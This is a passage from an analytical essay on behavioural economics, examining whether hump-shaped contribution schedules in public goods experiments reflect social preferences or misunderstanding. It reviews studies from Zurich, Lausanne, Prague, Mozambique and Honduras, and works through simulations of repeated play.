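Nearly all the studies in Thöni and Volk's pool took place in high-income countries, mostly with students. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) instead ran an experiment measuring conditional cooperation among people in Ethiopia who depend on shared forests. In *Conditional cooperation and costly monitoring explain success in forest commons management*, they relate these measurements to how well the groups look after their forests. The study suggests that contribution schedules are related to behavior outside the experiment.

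It is less useful for comparing type frequencies, because Rustagi and colleagues defined some types differently. According to Schäffer and colleagues, the Rustagi team counted people as free riders even if they gave one unit out of 20, and counted only those who always gave the maximum as altruists. Under Thöni and Volk's definitions, someone who always gives one unit is an unconditional cooperator.

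The results from Mozambique depart furthest from the usual pattern. Allen and colleagues interviewed 1,248 people in 156 rural communities where a charity was introducing school meals. Every household had a child of primary-school age and so stood to benefit. The interviewers gave each respondent 100 meticais, worth about $1.55, and asked how much they would donate to the programme if none of the seven other households interviewed in their community donated, if one did, and so on up to seven. They then asked the same questions about volunteering for up to ten shifts a week. A coin flip decided whether these conditional answers or an unconditional one would count.

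Under Thöni and Volk's rules, 57% of the donation schedules fitted no type. Only 16% of respondents were conditional cooperators and fewer than 1% were free riders. Allen and colleagues therefore inverted two of the definitions to add "counter conditional cooperators", who give less as others give more, and "V-shaped cooperators", whose giving falls and then rises. With these types added, 30% of respondents were counter conditional cooperators and 19% were V-shaped, while the hump-shaped share fell from 11.5% to just under 10%. For volunteering, 35% were counter conditional cooperators and 9% were hump-shaped.

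Both new types had appeared in earlier laboratory experiments, but rarely. Schäffer and colleagues list a handful of cases, the most striking from an Italian experiment in which 6 of 36 participants gave less as others gave more. In their own survey, they found one V-shaped schedule and no counter conditional cooperators.

The programme may explain much of the difference. A school kitchen needs only a limited amount of help, unlike the project in the linear game. Allen and colleagues report that each school had ten meal shifts a week and needed two or three volunteers for each, or 20 to 30 places in total. When respondents did not know what the others would do, they offered 4.9 shifts on average, so about four to six such volunteers could fill the rota. A parent who offers fewer shifts when seven neighbours are already helping may just be responding to how much work is left.

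The question also differed in that its rows showed how many other households gave something, not how much they gave on average. The last row could therefore mean seven large donations or seven tiny ones, and someone who wanted to match the others' generosity could not tell how much to give. The interviewers asked about one row at a time, in rising or falling order, whereas laboratory participants see the whole table and can check that their answers are consistent.

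A shorter table also makes accidental patterns more likely. Eight entries drawn at random from a normal distribution would have a correlation of 0.5 or more about one time in ten, compared with about one time in a hundred for 21 entries. The rules for a hump are even looser, because one side of the turning point may contain only three entries, and three random entries have a correlation of 0.5 or more one time in three. So although the Mozambican hump share is close to the 10% in Thöni and Volk's pool, it only weakly supports that figure.

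But random answers would not produce nearly twice as many falling schedules as rising ones. Respondents' average donation also fell as more households gave, with a small rise at the end. Allen and colleagues accept that the interview method may have contributed to the results, but think its effect would have to be dramatic to explain them on its own. They suggest that both the respondents' preferences and the payoffs from the programme differed from those in earlier studies.

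Allen and colleagues asked respondents how much people in their community trusted and helped one another, then compared those above and below the median score. Among respondents whose donation schedules fitted a type, 16% of the less trusting half had hump-shaped schedules, compared with 10% of the more trusting half. Conditional cooperators were more common in the more trusting half, at 19% compared with 15%. For volunteering, the hump-shaped share differed by only three percentage points between the halves, which could be due to chance.

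## Whether the hump is a preference or a misunderstanding

A contribution schedule shows what someone wants only if they understand what each entry costs them. In the linear game, zero is the most profitable entry in every row. People who wrongly believe that the most profitable entry depends on what the others give may fill in a schedule that rises, falls or does both, just to make money. The evolutionary biologist Maxwell Burton-Chellew and several co-authors have argued that many conditional cooperators misunderstand the game in this way. The dispute has mostly been about conditional cooperation, but several of the experiments are also relevant to the hump.

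### The same table with computers

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West compared how people play with other people and with computers, which gain nothing from generosity, in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). Their participants divided into the same types with computers as with people, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. According to Katuščák and Miklánek, about half of the participants cooperated conditionally with the computers. In a university press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said many conditional cooperators seem to think generosity will earn them money.

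The 2016 study had only 72 participants, of whom about seven would show a hump-shaped pattern at the usual rate. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, repeated the comparison with 845 participants in Lausanne. Each participant filled in the standard 21-row table twice, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computers. The computers contributed random amounts, and participants had to click a button to confirm that they understood who was in their group. Nobody else could gain from contributions to the computer group, so both selfish and altruistic participants should have entered zero in every row of that table.

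Most participants also cooperated conditionally with computers. The average entry was 6.8 tokens with people and 6.0 with computers. The share of conditional cooperators fell only from 76% to 69%, and the share of free riders rose from 10% to 17%. Someone who understands the game and cares about fairness would be expected to cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers, but only 7% of participants did this. Even when the table came pre-filled with zeros, 37 of 64 participants replaced them with a conditionally cooperative schedule for the computers.

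Burton-Chellew and colleagues did not count hump-shaped schedules separately, so these fall into the remaining 15% in each condition, together with irregular schedules and a few people who always gave the same amount. Of the 140 people who free rode with computers, 73 had also given nothing to people and 61 had been conditional cooperators. Only 6 came from the remaining group, which had 123 members when playing with people. If 10% of the sample, about 85 people, had hump-shaped schedules with people, at least 79 of them gave something to computers. The published totals don't show whether they repeated their humps, but very few people in the remaining group behaved as if they understood that giving to a computer is a pure loss.

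People may give to a computer for reasons other than misunderstanding. They may cooperate out of habit, without thinking about who benefits, or may not believe that they are really playing with computers. Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that either explanation would also undermine the usual reading of the experiments with people, because habit can mislead people in any artificial situation, and someone who distrusts the instructions may also doubt that their human partners exist. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers a preference directly from a contribution table, but it does not show that these people have no social preferences.

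### How a mistake could produce a hump

Many participants mistake the linear game for one in which the best choice depends on what others do. Burton-Chellew and colleagues mention two such games. In a threshold game, the project pays only if the group contributes enough. In a stag hunt, taking part pays only if the others do too. Earlier studies, including *Self-interested learning is more important* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), had found the same error. This misunderstanding is meant to explain why selfish people match others' contributions, but a similar one can also make a contribution schedule turn down as others give more.

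Suppose a selfish participant thinks that the project pays each member the usual 0.4 per token, but only if the group's total reaches 40. When the others average 9, they contribute 27 tokens, so this participant would give the missing 13 to get 16 back. When the others average 10, only 10 tokens are missing, and when they average 14, none are. When they average 8 or less, the missing tokens would cost at least as much as the project returned, so the participant gives nothing.

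Another participant might be a sincere conditional cooperator who thinks the project has no use for more than 40 tokens. This person matches the others until doing so would take the total above 40, and then gives only what is still needed to reach it.

| Others' average | Tokens missing from 40 | Selfish, thinks the project pays nothing below 40 | Conditional cooperator, thinks tokens above 40 are wasted |
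|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both schedules count as humps under Thöni and Volk's rules. The selfish one fits the Zurich data badly, because the six students there came close to matching the others from the first rows on, while this participant enters nothing until row 9. The conditional cooperator's schedule is a better fit. It also turns at exactly 10, since four people giving 10 each supply 40 tokens. (It falls faster than the tent schedule, by three tokens a row instead of one.)

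A hump can be both a preference and a misunderstanding. The conditional cooperator in the last column wants to do their share and is mistaken only about what further contributions are worth. The same schedule would be sensible if the project needed just 40 tokens, because further contributions would add nothing.

Participants could also produce a hump without any theory of the payoffs. Some may copy the number printed beside each box until it starts to look expensive, or treat the middle of the table as the natural place to start contributing less.

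### What comprehension questions can detect

Asking people what they believe should help show whether mistaken beliefs affect the shape of their contribution schedules. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the 2016 experiment with a stricter quiz that participants had to answer correctly before continuing. They then asked how much a person should contribute to maximise their own benefit if the other members contribute 30 tokens in total. By this measure, between 2.5% and 4% of participants misunderstood the game. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences explain most giving to people, and suggested that social norms may explain giving to computers.

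Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. In the second of the two studies, participants answered a question from the 2016 experiment about whether the contribution that maximises a player's earnings depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but 74% answered incorrectly. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some participants may think their own choice can influence the others within the same round.

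The difference between the two questions matters for interpreting the hump. The first question covers only one row in the middle of the table, since 30 tokens from three people is an average of 10. Participants who know that contributing zero pays best in that row may still believe that this isn't true in other rows. The second question asks about that belief directly, but its wording may mislead people. Someone guessing between yes and no would be wrong half the time, so 74% wrong answers suggest that many participants either held a false belief or misread the question, but we can't tell which from this figure alone.

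Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, describe a better test, a paid six-item task on what is best for the individual and for the group. Participants were substantially confused about both, and how confused they were depended on whether the instructions described the game as giving to the project or taking from it. Strømland and colleagues report that in that experiment, which had 2,042 participants, about 40% got a question like Wang's wrong despite having passed a quiz, and that the mix of types differed substantially with people's understanding. Wang, Li and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

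People also make mistakes when generosity and self-interest favor the same choice. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West looked at ten games in which the MPCR was above 1, so that contributing everything was best for both the individual and the group. The 255 participants began by contributing only 66% of their endowment on average. Neither selfishness nor altruism explains why they held back the rest, though spite could.

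However, only two humps appeared in the Hungarian online survey, even though nearly half of its respondents got at least one payoff question wrong. So a poor grasp of the payoffs can't be enough to produce a hump. If confusion contributes, its effect must depend on how the experimenter presents the task or on the kind of mistake people make.

### Conditioning on a meaningless number

Katuščák and Miklánek ran their experiment in Prague with 191 students. The groups consisted of four real people rather than computer players, and all four benefited from contributions. Each student had 10 tokens, and the MPCR was 0.75. Instead of answering control questions, the students spent three minutes with a simulator that displayed everyone's earnings after each one-token change. They made 91 clicks on average.

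The students then filled in four tables, in varying order, each with a row for every value from 0 to 10. The tables looked alike but the number in each row meant something different:

- In the standard table, it was the average that the other three members had chosen to contribute.
- In the second, it was still the average contribution of the other three, but the experimenters set their contributions equal to the choices of three people from outside the group. Returning a kindness to the members was no longer possible.
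- In the third, a computer picked the other members' contributions at random. The number no longer showed what any person had thought right, so there was nothing to conform to, but it still affected who ended up richer.
- In the last, the number was the average of three random draws that had nothing to do with anyone's contribution.

Any response to the number in the last table must come from confusion, anchoring or something similar. Katuščák and Miklánek assumed that the influences add up, and subtracted the slope of the average schedule in each table from the slope in the one before. They attributed 65% of conditional cooperation to these residual factors, 24% to dislike of unequal earnings, 10% to conformity and almost nothing to reciprocity. This calculation leaves out the hump, because a tent schedule has a slope of zero in every table, so the type shares are more informative about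 it.

| Type | Members' own choices | Outsiders' choices | Computer's choices | Unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 57.6% | 56.0% | 52.9% | 40.8% |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 12.6% | 13.6% | 15.7% | 12.6% |
| Free riders | 12.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 9.4% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 17.3% |
| Other | 8.4% | 11.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

Conditional cooperation was markedly rarer when the numbers in the table were unrelated to the other members' contributions, but there were 24 hump-shaped schedules in both that table and the standard one. With the unrelated numbers, a student with a hump gave more as a random number rose to about 5 and less as it rose further, which no attitude towards the other members can justify.

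This is the most direct evidence that a hump need not express a social preference, but it doesn't show whether the same 24 students produced the humps in both tables. If they did, their schedules had little to do with other people. If they were mostly different students, the humps in the last table could be accidents, which are easier to produce in 11 rows than in 21, while some of those in the standard table could be deliberate. Also, although the two counts are equal, with so few people chance could hide a real difference of up to about seven percentage points.

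Students might have carried a schedule over from one table to the next without noticing that the number had changed. This does not explain the conditional cooperation, because 48% of the students who saw the unrelated numbers first still filled in a conditionally cooperative schedule. Katuščák and Miklánek do not report this check for the hump.

### Changing what each token is worth

The best evidence that some people understand the game comes from *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022), a University of East Anglia study in which 148 participants filled in schedules for four games. Participants allocated 20 numbered tokens by clicking on them, and the screen showed the value of each one. A token in the project always paid 40p to every member. In the standard linear game, a participant who kept a token received £1 for it.

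In the other three games, the value of keeping a token varied, so that even a selfish person should contribute something. In one game, the most profitable contribution was always 7. As the others gave more, it fell from 9 to 4 in another game and rose from 4 to 11 in the third. A participant who gave less than the most profitable amount made everyone worse off, including themselves.

These games separate people who match out of habit from people who understand the payoffs. If the others average 3 tokens in the game where 7 is most profitable, someone who copies them without thinking gives 3, which lowers everyone's earnings. The typical strong conditional cooperator instead gave the most profitable amount when the others gave less than about 7, and matched the others above that level. Where the most profitable amount fell as others gave more, their contribution schedule first fell and then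 rose.

Only four of the 148 participants systematically made choices that hurt everyone in all three games. Fallucchi and colleagues concluded that most strong conditional cooperators know which choice would earn them the most, and follow a norm of matching others when it does not harm the group. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that conditional cooperators are mostly confused, although it applies only to the 27% of participants who matched others closely. Weak conditional cooperators varied much more in how they responded to the new payoffs.

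The experiment can't show whether hump-shaped contributors are equally sophisticated, because it found none. In the linear game, 37 of the 148 participants were neither free riders nor conditional cooperators, and none of those 37 had a clear hump. A rate of 10% would have produced about 15 humps among the 148, so chance is very unlikely to explain their absence. Conditional cooperators made up 53%, well within the usual range.

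The most obvious difference from earlier experiments is that the screen showed, beside every token, that it pays 40p to each member however many other tokens are already in the project. Someone who sees this is less likely to imagine a threshold or a ceiling. If that is why the hump disappeared, the hump was largely a product of misunderstanding. But participants also saw just three rows at a time and clicked instead of typing, which may have made it harder to enter a neat rise and fall. The sample also had more people than usual who gave about 10 tokens in every row. They took much longer over the control questions, 201 seconds on average compared with about 115 for the main types, and may have chosen the middle because they were unsure. Some of them might have filled in a hump in an ordinary table.

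### Whether people keep their type

People can repeat a mistake, so a stable schedule is not necessarily a reasoned one. But if hump-shaped contributors changed type much more often than others, the hump would be harder to treat as a lasting trait.

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) measured the same people's schedules repeatedly over five months. The mix of types was very stable, but individuals' types were less so. The share of hump-shaped schedules could therefore stay the same even if different people produced them each time.

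In the Lausanne experiment, 86% of those who were conditional cooperators with people were also conditional cooperators with computers, and 87% of free riders remained free riders. The totals imply that between 71% and 80% of everyone else stayed outside these two types. This only loosely limits how often people kept a hump-shaped schedule, because someone who switched from a hump to an irregular schedule would still count as having stayed.

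Even small changes in the task alter how some people are classified. In Prague, 13% of the people classified as conditional cooperators in the standard table were classified differently when outsiders' choices replaced those of group members, although the overall share of each type barely changed.

Errors of this kind could make a rare type seem less stable in a retest than a common one, even if everyone who truly belongs to the rare type is perfectly consistent. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 are conditional cooperators and 10 are hump-shaped contributors who fill in a hump every time. If 5% of the conditional cooperators produce an accidental hump in any one test, the experimenter will count 13 humps, 3 of them accidental. In a second test, about 10 of those 13 people, or 78%, will produce a hump again, while 95% of those who looked like conditional cooperators the first time will look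 like conditional cooperators again.

The evidence on the hump across different games comes only from seven online workers studied by Eichenseer and Moser. Most of them played the prisoner's dilemma as a tent schedule predicts, but this is equally consistent with a deliberate hump and one caused by confusion.

Conditional cooperation looks less like a fixed trait when the payoffs change. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, participants played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers cooperated conditionally in all eight, and most changed their strategy between games. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first mover more. Both social preferences and random errors could produce this pattern. Games with only two choices cannot reveal a hump, so these results don't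 show whether the turning point responds to incentives in the same way.

### Telling a reasoned hump from a confused one

A hump-shaped table is not enough to show a preference, because people also produce such tables in response to meaningless numbers. On balance, the results from Prague and East Anglia suggest that many of the humps in ordinary samples come from misunderstanding or from the layout of the task. They do not rule out a smaller group who understand the game and still choose to give less to generous partners. If 10% of participants are hump-shaped contributors, a study with 150 to 200 participants contains only 15 to 20 of them, too few to divide reliably into those who understand the game and those who don't.

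A decisive test would have the same people fill in the standard table and then one for computer partners. A person whose hump reflects how they want to treat others should enter zero throughout for the computers, while someone who has misread the payoffs should enter another hump. The experimenter would also ask which contribution earns the participant most, and how much one more token adds to the others' earnings, when the others average 5, 10 and 20. Someone whose hump is a preference should answer both questions correctly in all three cases.

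A third table could describe a project that actually does stop paying once it holds 40 tokens. Conditional cooperators who understand both games would match the others' average at every level in the linear game, but would start giving less in this one once that average passed 10. Those who had assumed the linear game had the same ceiling would start giving less at 10 in both. Another version could keep the game the same but list more high averages than low ones, which would move the middle of the table to row 15. Anyone who starts giving less at the middle row only because it is the middle should then do so at row 15.

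Part of this test can be done with the existing public Lausanne data, which contain two full tables from each of 845 people. Researchers could apply the hump rules to both tables and count how many participants who showed a hump with people gave nothing to computers, and how many showed the same hump with computers.

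## What hump-shaped contributors do in repeated play

A hump-shaped schedule affects other players only if the person who reported it also follows it in an ordinary game, without a table of the others' possible average contributions to fill in. The falling part also matters only when the others contribute a lot, which seldom happens in repeated games.

### Forecasting a contribution

Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 Zurich students fill in the standard table and also play ten ordinary rounds. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders, 12% were hump-shaped contributors and 10% fitted no type. The experimenters reshuffled the groups of four every round, so students had little reason to build a relationship. Students also stated each round how much they expected the others to give on average, and earned a small bonus if they were close. Half of the sessions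 began with the table and half with the ten rounds, and the completed tables looked much the same either way.

Contributions fell in all six sessions, from about 8 tokens at the start to about 2 at the end. Fischbacher and Gächter predicted each contribution from the student's table and stated belief.

Suppose a student expects the others to average 10 tokens, but they average only 6. Students' next belief was typically 0.57 times their old belief, plus 0.42 times what the others had just given, plus 0.1, so this student would expect about 8.3 in the next round. A typical table entry for that average was 4.5 tokens, but students gave more than their tables implied. The best-fitting rule for contributions was 0.24 times the table entry plus 0.67 times the belief, minus 0.5, which gives 6.1 tokens here. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some people may have contributed a little extra to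 keep expectations high, even though their partners changed.

The rule accounts for about a third of the variation in contributions. When Fischbacher and Gächter left out the students who fitted no type, the weights for the remaining 126 changed to 0.44 on the table entry and 0.55 on the belief.

### Whether the falling limb appears in play

Only about 17 of those 126 students were hump-shaped contributors, and Fischbacher and Gächter did not estimate a separate rule for them. If the common rule held for someone with a tent-shaped schedule, that person's contributions would not follow the schedule's decline. They would give 9.6 tokens when expecting the others to average 10, and 10.6 when expecting an average of 20, because the rise in belief would slightly outweigh the fall in the table entry. The table counted for more in the last five rounds, and with those weights the contribution would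 fall, but only from 9.8 to 7.4.

These figures may be misleading because most of the 126 were conditional cooperators, whose table predictions rise and fall with their beliefs. Fitting the rule to only the hump-shaped contributors in the same data could settle the matter, although few of them will have expected averages well above 10.

In 2012, Fischbacher and colleagues compared tables with direct play, and their results raise a similar doubt. People acted consistently with their tables in a one-shot game and in the later rounds of a repeated game. Most inconsistencies came in the early rounds, when others are also most likely to give more than half of their endowment. Tables therefore predict behavior well on average, but least well in the rounds when a hump would be visible.

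### When people change their schedules

Forecasts of this kind assume that a schedule stays the same while beliefs change. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested this by asking 134 people in Trento for a new schedule in each of ten rounds. In their simpler two-player game, each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to the other, who received three times that amount. One player moved first, and everyone stated in advance how they would respond as second mover to each possible transfer. Someone who responds to 50 with 50 but to 100 with nothing is a hump-shaped contributor. With such a second mover, both players earn 200 tokens if the first mover transfers 50, but if the first mover transfers 100, the second mover earns 400 and the first mover nothing.

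Only 26% of participants kept the same strategy throughout. Andreozzi and colleagues counted a person as stable if their type in the first round was also their most frequent type in the last five rounds. By this measure, 27 of 35 free riders were stable, but only 16 of 54 perfect conditional cooperators and 3 of 10 hump-shaped contributors. The last two rates are about equal, though with only ten hump-shaped contributors, their true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Many perfect conditional cooperators became free riders, and almost nobody moved the other way. Most of the original ten hump-shaped contributors changed type, but the number of hump-shaped schedules stayed roughly constant, so other participants must have adopted the pattern.

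Andreozzi and colleagues offer three explanations for the decline. Some participants may have stopped reciprocating because they learned that others did not. Selfish participants may have needed several rounds to see that returning a transfer to a stranger does not pay. Or people may have cooperated early because they could meet the same partners again, and stopped as the end approached. In half of the sessions, first movers saw their partner's entire schedule, which should have sped up the decline if the first explanation were the main one. Seeing the schedule made no difference, so Andreozzi and colleagues lean towards the second explanation.

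In Zurich, by contrast, ten rounds of ordinary play did not change the mix of schedules. But each student filled in only one table for money, so the experiment could not show whether individuals changed. Andreozzi and colleagues note that nearly half of the participants in the five-month study by Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok changed type at least once.

### What drives the decline

Fischbacher and Gächter used simulated players to separate the effect of schedules from that of beliefs. When these players contributed exactly what they believed others would, contributions stayed at the initial 8 tokens, whether beliefs adjusted gradually, as the students' did, or copied others' contributions in the last round. When the players followed the students' real schedules, contributions fell. The simulation tracked the real decline closely when beliefs adjusted gradually and contributions depended on both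 schedules and beliefs, in the mixture observed among the students. When beliefs copied the last round, simulated contributions fell much faster than the real ones.

Fischbacher and Gächter then gave every simulated player the same average schedule, 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. Simulated contributions declined almost as before but levelled off towards the end, while the real ones kept falling. If players expect others to repeat their last contributions, this schedule leads a group towards 1.7 tokens each, the level at which everyone gives the same as the others. They concluded that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it, because most people want to give somewhat less than others. The simulations would produce the same results if the schedules reflected misunderstanding, so they show which pattern of giving causes the decline but not the motive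 behind it.

An average schedule, which has no hump, reproduced most of the decline. This suggests that hump-shaped contributors had little influence on these groups, where contributions started at only 8 tokens. They should have more influence in groups that start high.

### One hump-shaped member among three who match

In this example, the four members of a fixed group each give 16 tokens in the first round. In later rounds, each responds to the other three's average contribution in the previous round. Three members are perfect conditional cooperators, and the fourth follows the tent schedule. The last column shows what happens if the fourth member is instead a free rider who gives nothing from the start.

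| Round | Each cooperator, with a tent player | Tent player | Each cooperator, with a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.4 |

In the second round, the cooperators give 16 tokens again because everyone gave 16 in the first, while the tent player gives 20 minus 16, or 4. In the third round, the cooperators give 12, the average they saw the others give, while the tent player, who saw the other three give 16, gives 4 again. In the fourth round, the cooperators give 9.3 and the tent player, having seen them give 12, gives 8. From then on everyone is below the turning point, and all four approach 9 tokens each.

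The four players settle at 9 tokens each because matching the others' average keeps the group's total constant. Each token that one player gives adds a third of a token to what each of the other three gives in the next round. The tent player stops matching only when the others average more than 10 tokens, and then lowers the total by two tokens for every token by which their average exceeds 10. The total therefore falls from 64 to 52, then to 40, and finally to 36, where it stays.

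Higher starting contributions lead to lower final ones. If all four players begin at 20 tokens, they end up at 8.3 each, but if they begin at 10, they stay there. Having more tent players also lowers the final level. Groups that start at 16 settle at 8 with two tent players, 7 with three, and 4 with four.

The tent player gains from this only briefly. They earn 36.8 tokens in the second round and 32 in the third, compared with 29.6 per round if everyone had stayed at 16. But over ten rounds they earn about 277 tokens, less than the 296 they would have earned by matching. With new partners every round, as in Zurich, much of this loss would fall on other people.

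A free rider does far more damage. The cooperators' contributions shrink by a third each round because one of the three people they respond to always gives nothing. The same decline would occur in the first group if its fourth member stopped following the tent schedule and began to free ride, as some of the participants in Trento may have done.

Self-serving bias would erode the first group's cooperation too. If the three cooperators give only 90% of what the others average, they are down to 5.0 tokens each by the tenth round and still falling. Four such cooperators without a hump-shaped player would be at 6.2, so the hump-shaped player lowers their contributions by little more than a token. With a free rider in that player's place, the three cooperators would be at 0.2. Real conditional cooperators often give less than 90% of what the others average, which makes the hump even harder to detect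 in the path of a group's contributions.

### Which outcomes can last

The level at which a group settles is an equilibrium in the sense of Wolff's *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?*, meaning that everyone gives exactly what their own schedule prescribes in response to the others, so nobody wants to change. A group of four perfect conditional cooperators has an equilibrium at every common contribution from 0 to 20. Replacing one of them with a tent player removes the equilibria above 10, and replacing one with a free rider leaves only the one at zero.

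A falling limb can also leave a group with no equilibrium in whole tokens. This cannot happen when no schedule falls. If everyone starts at zero and repeatedly responds to the others, contributions can only rise or stay the same, and they must eventually stop changing because nobody can give more than their endowment. But a tent player paired with someone who always gives 5 tokens more than their partner can cycle forever. If the tent player gives 7, the partner gives 12, and the tent player responds with 8. The partner then gives 13, which brings the tent player back to 7. No pair of whole-token contributions satisfies both schedules.

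Wolff collected schedules from 394 people in Konstanz under three versions of the linear game and calculated the equilibria of every possible group of participants within each version.

| | Three players, MPCR 0.5 | Two players, MPCR 0.67 | Two players, MPCR 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who were hump-shaped | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| Groups whose only equilibrium is zero from everyone | 60.1% | 38.1% | 29.8% |
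| Groups with a single equilibrium that includes some giving | 2.1% | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Groups with several equilibria | 37.7% | 31.3% | 57.0% |
| Groups with no equilibrium | 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Groups without an equilibrium were rare, so humps and irregular schedules seldom make a stable outcome impossible. Such groups were most common in the version with a 0.67 return, where 20% of participants fitted no type. Many groups could have sustained generous giving. In the three-player game, 21.4% had both an equilibrium at zero and one in which members gave at least 80% of their endowment on average. However, Wolff allowed only six contribution levels, so someone who wanted to give slightly less than the others had to either match them or drop a whole step. This may have created cooperative equilibria that would not exist on a finer scale.

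Inexperience and the sight of an ordered table cannot explain all hump-shaped schedules. Participants had all taken part in a public goods experiment before, and they saw the others' possible contributions one at a time, in random order. Hump-shaped schedules were still about as common as usual in two of the three versions. However, the two-player games asked for only six answers, which makes it easier to produce a hump by accident.

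*Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"* (Wolff, 2025) used these equilibria to predict how often people in other experiments would choose each contribution. Where a group had several equilibria, the prediction was the one with the highest joint earnings. These predictions were more accurate than those of the rival models in all five two-player data sets, and about as accurate as the best of them in three-player games. In most of these experiments, participants knew nothing about their partners' schedules.

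In a new experiment reported in Wolff's working-paper version of the same article, 152 participants saw their partner's schedule before contributing. Among those for whom an equilibrium existed, 51% contributed exactly an equilibrium amount. Random guessing would get a sixth right, but predicting zero for everyone got 41%. Among the 50 people with several equilibria to choose from, 36% chose the one with the highest joint earnings, 26% chose a less generous one, and 36% made a contribution that fitted none. Wolff suspects this disagreement is one reason contributions decline in repeated games even when cooperation could last. On this account, group members start with different contributions, and because they match each other imperfectly, contributions then fall.

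Participants in that experiment also filled in the table three times in one session, and only 66 of the 152 gave nearly the same answers each time. They seem to have expected such inconsistency from one another. When they saw another person's first table and estimated how likely that person was to repeat the answers, their estimates were about 18 percentage points lower for hump-shaped contributors than for free riders, and about 16 points lower for conditional cooperators who matched imperfectly. Partners may therefore find it hard to rely on a hump-shaped contributor even if they know that person's schedule.

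### Villages where high giving lasted

Cooperation can persist in repeated play. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 adults in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Each had 12 lempiras per round, with a marginal per capita return of 0.4, and a session paid roughly two to six times the typical daily cash income. The average contribution fell only from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, or half of the endowment.

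Villagers tended to remain high or low contributors. Of the 1,527 who started high, giving at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 1,055 were still high in the tenth. Of the 1,064 who started low, 195 ended high. In a statistical model with two hidden states, average giving was 9.1 lempiras in the high state and 4.1 in the low one. Villagers in the high state had a 97% chance of staying there in the next round, and those in the low state had a 99% chance.

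Papamichalis and colleagues interpret this as a split between two self-reinforcing paths, with a tipping point at about 5.75 lempiras. But in their estimates, villagers who gave less than that tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more than that tended to give less. With a tipping point, contributions would move away from that level, not toward it. Villages where about 60% of players started as high contributors had an even chance of finishing high. If finishing high means ending with a majority of high contributors, an ordinary decline in contributions could produce the same threshold, because the overall share of high contributors fell from 59% to 48%.

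The persistence is better evidence, but it may partly reflect lasting differences between people. Estimates of how strongly villagers followed their group's last contributions range from almost no response to a one-for-one response, depending on the statistical method. The villagers also played in fixed groups without knowing when the game would end, so even selfish players had a reason to keep cooperation going. The Zurich students mostly lacked that reason.

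The villagers did not fill in contribution tables, so nobody knows how many of them were hump-shaped contributors. The models of how they responded to their groups also assume that an increase in others' giving has the same kind of effect at every level, so they would miss people who give less after an especially generous round. The data include more than 25,000 decisions, many of them made in groups that gave over half of their endowment, which makes them a better place than the Zurich experiment to look for the falling side of the hump in ordinary play.

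## Which theories of social preference can produce a hump

Some hump-shaped contributors may understand the linear game and mean what they enter in the table. If so, their preferences must make it sensible to match others who give a little but hold back when others give a lot. *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) surveys the main theories of what people want besides money. In their usual forms, the theories below predict schedules that are flat, rising or falling. None predicts a rise followed by a fall, though some would with a small addition.

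Suppose the other three members each give x tokens and the person filling in the table gives g. Then

the giver earns 20 + 1.2x − 0.6g, and

each of the others earns 20 + 0.2x + 0.4g.

If each of the other group members contributes x tokens and the giver contributes g, the giver ends up x − g tokens ahead of each of them. Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 tokens whatever the value of x, so a hump has to come from a change in how much the giver values contributing.

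### Self-interest, warm glow and altruism

Someone who cares only about money contributes zero whatever the others give. Someone who feels a warm glow enjoys the act of giving. If the first tokens bring the most pleasure, this person gives until the pleasure of giving one more is worth less than 0.6. That might happen after 6 tokens, which would make the schedule a flat line at 6.

Warm glow could also make people give more as the others contribute more, because the others' contributions make them richer. Fallucchi and colleagues consider it reasonable that the glow would then matter more relative to money. To produce a hump, the glow would have to grow at first and then fade, perhaps because being one of many generous people is less satisfying. Fading alone wouldn't be enough, because the glow would then be strongest when the others give nothing, which is when hump-shaped contributors give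 least.

Fehr and Schmidt define altruists as people who are better off whenever anyone else earns more. If altruists value each token the others earn at a constant fraction of a token of their own, their schedule is again flat, with all 20 tokens given if the fraction is above 0.5 and none if it is below.

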